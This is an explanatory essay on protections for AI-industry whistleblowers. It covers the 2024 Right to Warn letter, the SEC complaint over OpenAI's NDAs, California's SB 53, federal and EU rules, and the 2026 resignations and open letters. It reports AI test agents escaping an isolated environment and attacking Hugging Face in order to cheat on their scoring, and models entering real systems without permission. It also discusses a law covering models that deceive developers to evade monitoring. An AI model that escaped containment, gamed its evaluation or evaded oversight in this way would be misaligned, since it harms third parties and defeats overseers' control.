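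On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

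1. to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by blocking vested economic benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

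The fourth request goes furthest because it would protect some leaks. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should first try a good anonymous channel, once one exists.

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory then working at an AI company who gave his name. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause twelve days earlier, but that mainly helped people who had already left. A current employee could still lose her job, her future equity and her manager's goodwill without breaking any contract.

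### The complaint to the SEC

In June, one or more other insiders filed a formal complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes them as "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. Their lawyer followed the complaint with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the press.

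The complaint concerned protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even if the agreements broke securities law, and give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

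OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had improved its exit papers, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). Both sides could be right about the documents they cite, because a company can have a generous policy and a restrictive contract at the same time. An employee who reads both has to guess which one the company's lawyers will rely on, and many would keep quiet rather than find out.

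The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell all past and current staff about their rights. Their lawyer said the SEC had responded, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and gave him until 15 August to provide the updated agreements, the number of requests staff had made to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. More than two years later, the complaint has no publicly known outcome.

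A fine might not have mattered much to OpenAI anyway. In 2026 the retailer Foot Locker accepted a $148,000 penalty under the SEC's whistleblower rule, over agreements that 148 former employees had signed. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that this was $1,000 per contract, and that earlier penalties were often much larger. At Foot Locker's rate, a thousand agreements would have cost OpenAI $1 million, when investors valued the company at about $80 billion. Chris Baker, a lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told the Post employers have learned that leaks can cost far more than litigation.

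### Whether there was a danger to disclose

Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, expected the June letter to describe the dangers of AI. In *The Open Letter*, he called it "baffling" that the letter dealt with contracts. He thought the signatories should speak out regardless of the consequences. He wrote that they were clever people who would always find work, and that they could write books.

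Hammond is right about the content of the 2024 disclosures, which didn't reveal a secret model, a concealed accident or a dangerous test result. The nearest thing was a Washington Post report of 12 July, in which employees said OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The letter contained no accusation this specific about a particular model. Still, the employees' accusation concerned how well the company had looked for dangers, and nobody claimed that it had found one and hidden it.

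The signatories wrote in the letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Kokotajlo's position supports this. He kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI by refusing the exit papers, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement when the company hired him, so he still couldn't tell everything he knew. OpenAI's release of former staff in May also left that kind of agreement in place, so a former researcher could call the company reckless but could not publish the internal test results that had convinced her.

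The confidentiality agreements explain why the public heard so few specifics, but they don't show that the hidden facts were alarming. The public record would look much the same if those facts were dull. An official with the right to see confidential material could have found out which was true, but the signatories pointed out that many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The whistleblowers sent their complaint to a financial regulator, which had a rule about contracts but no rule about dangerous AI.

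The insiders got the contracts changed quickly. Anyone could check the accusation by reading the documents, which executives had signed. Every employee with equity had a personal reason to be angry, even those who didn't worry about AI, and Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. OpenAI also lost little by conceding, since by its own account it had never used the power it was giving up.

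No AI model is known to have been delayed as a result of the disclosures. GPT-4o was already public when the first Vox article appeared, and neither the June letter nor the SEC complaint included a request to hold back a model. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said the complaint was "not about halting or destroying the development of AI". The insiders were trying to make it safer for others to speak up, and new laws and company policies on whistleblowing later included some of the changes they requested.

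Readers of the fictional memo in *AI 2027* can't check it as easily as they could a signed contract, and the company would lose its lead by acting on it. *AI 2027* also leaves out what the leaker had signed or stood to lose, though its lead author knew better than most people how much a leaker can lose.

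## What the law and company policy allow a whistleblower to disclose

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have no violation to report, because building a dangerous model can be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter had this problem.

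Legislators can narrow the gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also give AI companies new legal duties, so that more of the conduct that worries employees becomes illegal. California has done some of both.

An employer can usually dismiss someone who makes a disclosure the law doesn't protect, and may be able to sue them, but the disclosure isn't necessarily a crime.

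### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

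The law's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. In the silo in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the protection would probably cover the 10 alignment researchers and some of the 40 people in security, monitoring and risk assessment, but probably not the 140 who make the models more capable.

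These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
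- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that might put millions of people out of work doesn't count. The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, but the belief doesn't have to be correct.

She may also report violations of SB 53's other rules. A large company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A company that breaks its own plan therefore breaks the law, and employees outside the safety team can report that violation under California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. An engineer who makes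 models more capable could report that the company broke its plan, but she would have no clear protection for reporting a danger that the company had never promised to prevent.

An employee may report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers, the general public or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office collects reports of safety incidents.

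An employee who claims retaliation has to show, on the balance of probability, that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. A court can award her legal fees and temporarily block the punishment while the case continues. When deciding whether to block it, the court must consider how the punishment might deter her colleagues. A temporary block matters because a researcher who wins her case three years later will no longer have up-to-date knowledge of the models.

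Luskin (2025) criticises SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights. Outsiders can't yet judge how well the law works, because employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the attorney general doesn't have to publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027.

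### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, who questioned OpenAI about its employment agreements in 2024, introduced a broader bill on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five other sponsors from both parties. It would protect an AI company's current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs.

As it stands, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let insiders report any violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues' *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). They support the bill but ask for many changes, and published their analysis through the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders at AI companies. The bill also covers security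 weaknesses that might let a foreign power acquire the technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The phrase about an appropriate response could make a case harder to win in court, because an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and Gitau and colleagues fear that an employer could point to any step, even a cosmetic one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain holds meetings about its suspect model, and its chief executive later offers extra training and closer monitoring. A good lawyer could argue that these steps were an appropriate response. The proposed fix is to delete the phrase, so that a report of the danger would be enough.

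Under the bill, insiders could go to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek her job back, compensation, and double back pay with interest. The employer could not use a nondisclosure agreement against her for a protected disclosure.

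Double back pay may do no more than replace a whistleblower's lost pay. The same analysis puts the median self-reported pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer loses her job for a year. If a court doubles only the cash half, she gets about $557,000, which is what she would have earned by keeping quiet. If the court counts the equity too, she gets about $1.1 million. American courts haven't settled how to treat equity that an employee has yet to earn, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include it explicitly.

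They also want to protect people who work for outside evaluators. A researcher at an organisation like METR might discover that a company had misreported its test results, but she is neither the company's employee nor its contractor. Foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer can lose the right to live in the United States along with their jobs, and the bill doesn't address immigration status.

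Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. One proposed amendment would make courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, though the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence.

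The bill has not become law, and Legal 500 listed it as pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

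They would then face a Republican president and a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts more pressure for rules on the most capable models and some openings for bipartisan laws, but treats their scope and timing as uncertain.

### Other states, and a law that might override them

New York's general labour law has no special AI provision, but it already protects some reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law. Employees, former employees and independent contractors can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. They usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

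Utah considered a bill, HB 286, that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the next session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

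Congress could also override state laws. The U.S. House discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had one section to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation and another on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models. Its two sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later split the draft into separate bills. The part about the most capable models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Trahan's office said the act would federalise the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

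The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Protection from retaliation isn't one of the three areas, so on that description, SB 53's protection for whistleblowers who report danger might well survive.

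If a federal law removed California's duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents, employees would have fewer violations to report, and the California law's protection for reporting them would be worth much less. The federal law's wording could therefore weaken whistleblowers' position without changing California's whistleblower section, though a court would have to decide how far it reached.

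Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. SB 53 would be more likely to survive under that version, although somebody would still have to decide which law was stricter. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't itself repeal a state law.

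### The European route to the press

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants. They must have learned of the problem through work and have reasonable grounds to think their information is true. If the employer later punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than the disclosure.

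The directive has the same gap, because it covers breaches of EU law in listed areas rather than danger in general. It does treat conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct doesn't strictly break the rule. The EU's AI Act narrows the gap further by requiring companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. A company that sees such a risk and does little about it may be in breach.

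The European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a channel for confidential and anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive's protection for people reporting breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Until then, an insider could use the channel but could not always count on protection from retaliation.

Unlike SB 53 or the American bill, the directive protects some disclosures to the public. An insider may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action by the deadline, normally three months. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the American bill. They acknowledge that letting employees go straight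 to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

Much of this may not help an employee in San Francisco. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and an American court does not have to apply those laws to an American employment contract. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not apply to models that the company uses only internally.

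### What companies offer

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can raise concerns with managers, with the legal or human resources teams, or through an anonymous hotline. The policy also recognises their right to go to government agencies.

Reporting a concern to the legal department is awkward because its lawyers work for the company and may later have to defend it against the employee who made the report. The company also generally controls whether her conversation with them stays confidential. A conscientious lawyer may still take the report to the board, but an employee who wants advice about her own interests needs her own lawyer.

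Anthropic chose a different recipient in the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in October 2024. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. An executive who understands the models is better placed than a lawyer to judge a technical warning, but may also have approved the decision in question. The process covered only breaches of the policy, so an employee could not use it to report that the policy itself was too weak.

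SB 53 now requires large companies in California to let covered employees report anonymously, to update them every month on the investigation, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. Sharing reports quarterly may be enough for a slow problem, but in *AI 2027* only about a month passes between the researchers' memo and the committee's vote.

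The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and offers insiders help that doesn't depend on their employer. It connects them with specialist lawyers, some of whom work for free, and gives grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. An insider can find out whether a test result is as alarming as it looks before she risks her job over it. Phrasing the question is difficult because the details that make a result alarming are often confidential.

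### The fictional leaker's options

The leaker in *AI 2027* sends the alignment researchers' memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. Suppose OpenBrain is in California, the memo isn't classified, and the laws of late 2026 apply. The leaker could be one of the ten alignment researchers.

If she gives the memo to her manager, SB 53 very probably protects her. She has reasonable cause to think a model may be evading its developer's control, and the manager has authority over her. OpenBrain might argue that circumstantial evidence doesn't establish a "specific" danger, and no court has settled how much evidence that word requires.

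She has the same protection if she sends the memo to California's attorney general. She could also argue that OpenBrain had broken the law. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident occurs if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Agent-4 has done that and OpenBrain knows, the company has 15 days to report it. OpenBrain would presumably reply that it had found only ambiguous signs and no incident.

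If the whistleblower sends the memo to the newspaper, SB 53 doesn't protect her. The company can dismiss her and may sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The newspaper also publishes Agent-4's test results on biological weapons. SB 53 would have protected her if she had taken those results to the attorney general, but it probably wouldn't have protected her for reporting the results on white-collar jobs.

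Suppose the leaker is one of the 140 people who make the models more capable. SB 53's protection for reports of danger probably doesn't cover her, even when she talks to her manager. She would have to rely on California's older law and show reasonable cause to believe that OpenBrain had broken a rule, such as the duty to report incidents. If Congress passed the federal bill, it would treat her like any other employee.

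| Instrument | To a manager | To California's attorney general | To a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, alignment researcher | Very probably protected | Very probably protected | Not protected |
| California's older law, other engineer | Only for a suspected violation of law | Only for a suspected violation of law | Not protected |
| Federal bill, if passed | Probably protected, unless the company "appropriately" responded | Uncertain | Not protected |
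| EU directive, if it applied to her | Protected for a suspected breach of covered EU law | Not an EU reporting channel | Possibly protected, if the danger was imminent |

The federal bill's entry for the state attorney general is uncertain because the bill mentions law enforcement agencies in general terms. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state attorneys general to the list, so they evidently doubt that this wording is enough.

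The lawful route might also have achieved less. California's attorney general could pass the report to the governor or the federal government, and sue OpenBrain for up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency duties, but SB 53 doesn't let him shut down a model. The report would also have stayed out of the public records, so it would not by itself have caused the outcry that helps bring about the 6–4 vote to slow down. A researcher who wanted that outcome would have had to give up her protection.

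### If the project is classified

A security clearance doesn't make everything an employee writes classified. The government can classify information that it owns or controls, or that a company produces for it. *AI 2027* doesn't say whether the memo is that kind of information, though under OpenBrain's defence contract it easily could be.

If the memo contained classified information, giving it to a manager with the right clearance and a need to see it would still be lawful. Sending it to California's attorney general would be much riskier, because a state office has no automatic right to federal secrets. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between an AI company and the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Giving the memo to a newspaper could be a crime under the Espionage Act, punishable by prison.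 Even the public-disclosure protection that Gitau and colleagues propose would exclude classified information.

The defence contract would also give OpenBrain's staff a protection that most AI employees lack. Federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees for telling a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection extends to employees outside the safety team, even if the danger they report isn't illegal. The law makes exceptions for intelligence work, and an employee would have to deliver a classified memo through secure channels to someone cleared to read it. With care and a good lawyer, the leaker might therefore have taken the memo to a congressional committee.

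## Resignations and open letters in 2026

Most of the best-known AI insiders of 2026 disclosed nothing confidential, so they had little need of whistleblower law. They resigned and said publicly, under their own names, what they thought of their employers. Others may have reported confidentially to an attorney general or a congressional committee, but outsiders cannot count those reports. The year's most alarming facts about AI models came mostly from the AI companies themselves, and in one case from a company that an AI model had attacked.

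### February and March

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the second week of February and explained why in the New York Times. OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, and the plan was already public. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, which gave the company what she called an "archive of human candor", and she feared that an advertising business would learn to exploit it. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig expected OpenAI to weaken those promises as advertising revenue came in. Scripps News quotes her as saying that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". She based her argument on incentives and on what had happened at Facebook.

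Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the same week. His letter said that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported on Hitzig's essay, the disputed dismissal of a safety executive, and an engineer's post about the "existential threat" of AI. OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month, according to a timeline in Gizmodo. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March on "principle" over how the company went ahead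 with a Defense Department partnership.

Hitzig resigned over a business plan, Kalinowski resigned over a military deal, and Sharma was vague about his complaint, so they had no common demand that a company could accept or refuse.

### A letter that a chief executive could sign

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it.

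This intrusion became public without an OpenAI employee having to leak it. Hugging Face detected it, contained it and reported it to the police before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. OpenAI then disclosed its part, and about a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real computer systems without permission. According to PBS, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

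On 28 July, staff at several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch and more than 1,200 by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

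Signing the statement was much safer than signing the Right to Warn letter had been in 2024, at least for an Anthropic employee whose chief executive had also signed. But the statement also asked less of the companies. It called on the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, and did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, not an immediate one.

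The reasoning was that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to less careful rivals. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the statement said that society might need to buy time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any one company to provide that time. The argument is respectable, but it is also convenient for an executive because it leaves others to act first.

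The statement showed worried researchers that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors would put their names to a similar worry, which helps explain what happened in September. It revealed nothing new about any model.

### Coxon's thread and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and announced it on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model is trained on huge quantities of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that people who build AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

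Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published his thread in Turkish translation. Much of it described what his colleagues thought. He said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. People at Anthropic understood the risks well, he said, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He urged researchers at AI companies to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

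Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He told the Wall Street Journal that he thought the company's safety efforts were sincere, and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to a summary of the interview in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

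He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity would vest. Leaving early cost him money, which countered the suspicion that he was talking up the company's power in order to raise the value of his shares. He was criticising OpenAI while still holding equity in it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who also did safety research there, backed Coxon's account. Newport wrote in a sceptical commentary, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, that former employees had made such claims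 before and that the replies were more shocking.

The replies also made Coxon more credible, because his main factual claim was about what people at the companies privately believed, and three of those people confirmed at least part of it under their own names while still employed there. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and confirming that he holds it doesn't show that it's accurate.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about 1 million in its first two days. Fortune's reporter complained that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the audience had changed. Polls in February and March had found for the first time that most Americans opposed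 data centres, and by September many voters were already angry with the industry over electricity prices. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

### Whether Coxon tipped a preference cascade

On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk agreed. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that the call came days after Coxon's warnings, without claiming that Coxon caused it. Zvi Mowshowitz went further in his newsletter, thezvi, by describing Coxon as "the tipping point for the current preference cascade".

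In a textbook preference cascade, 100 people privately hold the same view, and each will voice it once enough others have. The first needs no earlier speakers, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person speaks and everyone follows. But if the second person needs two earlier speakers instead of one, nobody joins the first, and observers take him for a crank even though all 100 people still hold the same view.

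If AI companies work like this, Coxon could have set off a large reaction with a warning much like those Leike and Sharma had given. His account of executives who sounded calm in public and frightened in private describes people waiting for others to speak. Hubinger's reply fits too, because he named Coxon and said he already held the view.

Lichtenberg discusses a different process, the availability cascade, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. This process can spread true and false warnings equally well, and it may explain what some of Coxon's audience believes. It doesn't explain Hubinger's opinion well, because his job had given him plenty of time to form one.

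The July attack and the companies' own results may instead have alarmed everyone, including Coxon. The order of events supports this explanation. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its work on frontier models after the Hugging Face attack. Altman had warned G20 officials about AI and cybersecurity the week before Coxon's post.

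Amodei doesn't fit the preference cascade well either. He had signed the July statement and repeatedly warned about uncontrolled models, so he was not revealing a hidden worry. In September he went further than the statement by calling for an immediate slowdown, and that change needs explaining.

Coxon's thread contains evidence for the rival account. He wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for US companies to agree on pacing. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he acknowledged his resignation alone would not slow the race.

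The timing is still suggestive. Suppose Amodei was certain to make his call in September or October, on a day that had nothing to do with Coxon. The chance of it falling within four days after the resignation would be 4 in 61, or about 7 per cent. But some days were much likelier than others, because OpenAI's news that week gave a chief executive who worried about speed several reasons to speak. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", and revealed on 8 September that a still more powerful model had produced a proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

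Dated drafts and messages would help distinguish between the explanations. If Amodei had a draft of his call in August, Coxon cannot have given him the idea, but might have led him to publish it sooner. If Amodei started writing on 9 September, and the companies also began messaging each other about a slowdown then, Coxon would look much more important.

Anonymous staff surveys would be better still, because they could help distinguish between the two explanations. In a preference cascade, private opinions would stay roughly the same in September while the number of people willing to state them jumped. If the incidents changed minds, private opinions would have shifted in July and August, before Coxon said anything. Both patterns could also appear in a milder form, since a frightening incident may change some people's minds and make others readier to say what they already thought.

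The two explanations are therefore compatible. After July, someone who had needed two colleagues to speak first might have needed only one. If Coxon had resigned in February instead of September, he might have had no more influence than Sharma. On the public evidence, the incidents better explain why executives wanted to slow down. Coxon probably did more to make the public and politicians listen, and may have brought the executives' call forward by days or weeks.

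### Interviews, sworn testimony and another resignation

After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published filmed interviews on a site called frominside.ai. The first twelve of the 22 interviews were with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, put it at 10 per cent or more and called that ridiculously high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work was reducing the risk.

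Palisade acknowledged that its interviewees were not a representative sample. It had approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams were overrepresented. A survey by AI Impacts in December 2024 reached a broader group of 1,489 people, though only about a tenth of those invited responded. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent harm was also 10 per cent. Nanda's figure is therefore less unusual than it sounds, and Irving's is well above the median.

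Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company paid her. The interviewees described the danger clearly but offered no agreed solution, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. But Irving told Reuters that the companies could stop unilaterally, and that they exaggerated how much the problem was purely one of coordination, the industry's main excuse.

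The New York City Council held a hearing on AI on 5 October. Coxon testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, asked for more transparency and a slower pace. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, was asked about China and answered that "misaligned AI is everyone's adversary", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

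At the New York City Council's AI oversight hearing, the former employees mostly repeated warnings they had given before. More unusually, the council got representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to answer questions under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after she threatened them with subpoenas. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported that Musk's SpaceX received a subpoena but did not attend, and that the city began legal action.

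Menin asked the companies to estimate the risk of catastrophe as a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the risk was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that humans could keep the models under control. That standard is more useful to critics than another probability would have been, because they can compare it with what OpenAI does.

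The council was considering ten bills, including one to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. However, a city has limited power over companies that train models elsewhere, and the bills were still at the hearing stage, far from becoming law.

David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI a few days earlier and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures and that they grow more dangerous as the models improve.

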